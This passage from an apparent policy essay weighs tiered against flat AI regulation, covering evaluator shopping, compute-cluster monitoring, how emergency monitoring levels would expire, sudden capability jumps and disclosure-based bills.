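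Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. Bullock also criticised the draft for not requiring a government licence, because evaluators might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. Cimino acknowledged that Anthropic had not yet decided how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

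A developer that shops around for a favourable evaluation could get one even if the evaluators are fairly good. Suppose that each of five evaluators has an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous ability. If the developer privately hires all five and submits only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. A public body could prevent this by assigning the evaluator and receiving every report directly.

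Independence would not make the tests reliable, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI blueprint, warns that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, a tribunal could more easily apply a trigger based on a confirmed incident than one based on a test score, but somebody may already have been harmed by the time an incident is confirmed.

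### Whether light monitoring would find the evidence

Level 1 cannot detect a developer that files no report. The fictional regulator found the shell company only because another developer's model had triggered Level 2.

Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips for a similar reason. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their proposal would therefore require governments to register and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s from the start. This would cover many of the chips that voluntary submission would miss, but it would also put many university laboratories under monitoring before anyone had evidence against them.

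A smaller correction would add to Level 1 random power-meter checks at the largest sites. The checks would need their own justification, but an occasional reading reveals little about any individual.

### Whether the levels would come down

Expiry dates have rarely ended surveillance powers, and the WHO's experience is also mixed. Its COVID-19 emergency lasted from January 2020 to May 2023. It declared an emergency over polio in 2014 and kept renewing it for more than a decade. Those renewals may well have been justified, since polio had not gone away, but they show that a three-month limit does not guarantee a short emergency.

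The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models ended quickly, but a company that cannot sell its product has a strong reason to fight back, and its customers notice at once. Few people would notice if a regulator kept collecting identity files for another six months. A monitoring law would therefore need someone to oppose renewal at each hearing, such as a lawyer whom the tribunal appoints to argue for a return to the lower level of monitoring.

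### Sudden jumps in ability

Steps that take months may be too slow if AI improves suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After another such jump, a developer far below the 10^26 threshold might be able to build a model that previously needed a frontier-sized run, without having to report it.

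They also argue that waiting could lead to more intrusive monitoring later. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and many more people run models than train them. This is a good argument for acting early, though it depends on the early controls preventing the dangerous model from being developed.

A tiered law could let the regulator skip a level in an emergency, provided the tribunal reviewed the decision within 72 hours. Amodei's outline suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Evaluators could test the model during that time.

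To be able to move quickly, the regulator would have to install meters and write telemetry software before it had evidence to justify using them. A later government could then switch on a system that was already built. Keeping the equipment with the cloud providers and requiring a tribunal's order to activate it would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### The case for a flat regime

The main alternative is to apply the same measures at all times, with strong safeguards. A Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal takes this approach to disclosure. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill because it would make developers disclose information about their systems and would help the government keep up with a fast-changing industry.

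A flat law is easier to understand because a company can read its duties in the statute without having to follow a tribunal's decisions about the current level of monitoring. Developers have less reason to hide bad test results, because those results do not trigger new monitoring. Overseers also inspect the same system every year, and nobody has to decide during a crisis whether the evidence is strong enough to justify more monitoring. But the state must justify every measure from the first day. A flat regime that included telemetry on thousands of customers would need evidence that governments do not yet have.

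If a tiered law and a flat law both allowed inspections only with a judge's approval, they would differ most over customer checks. The tiered law would start these checks only after a dangerous test result or incident, while the flat law would run them continuously. The flat law would be easiest to defend if it followed the limits on Germany's SIM-card register in *Breyer*.
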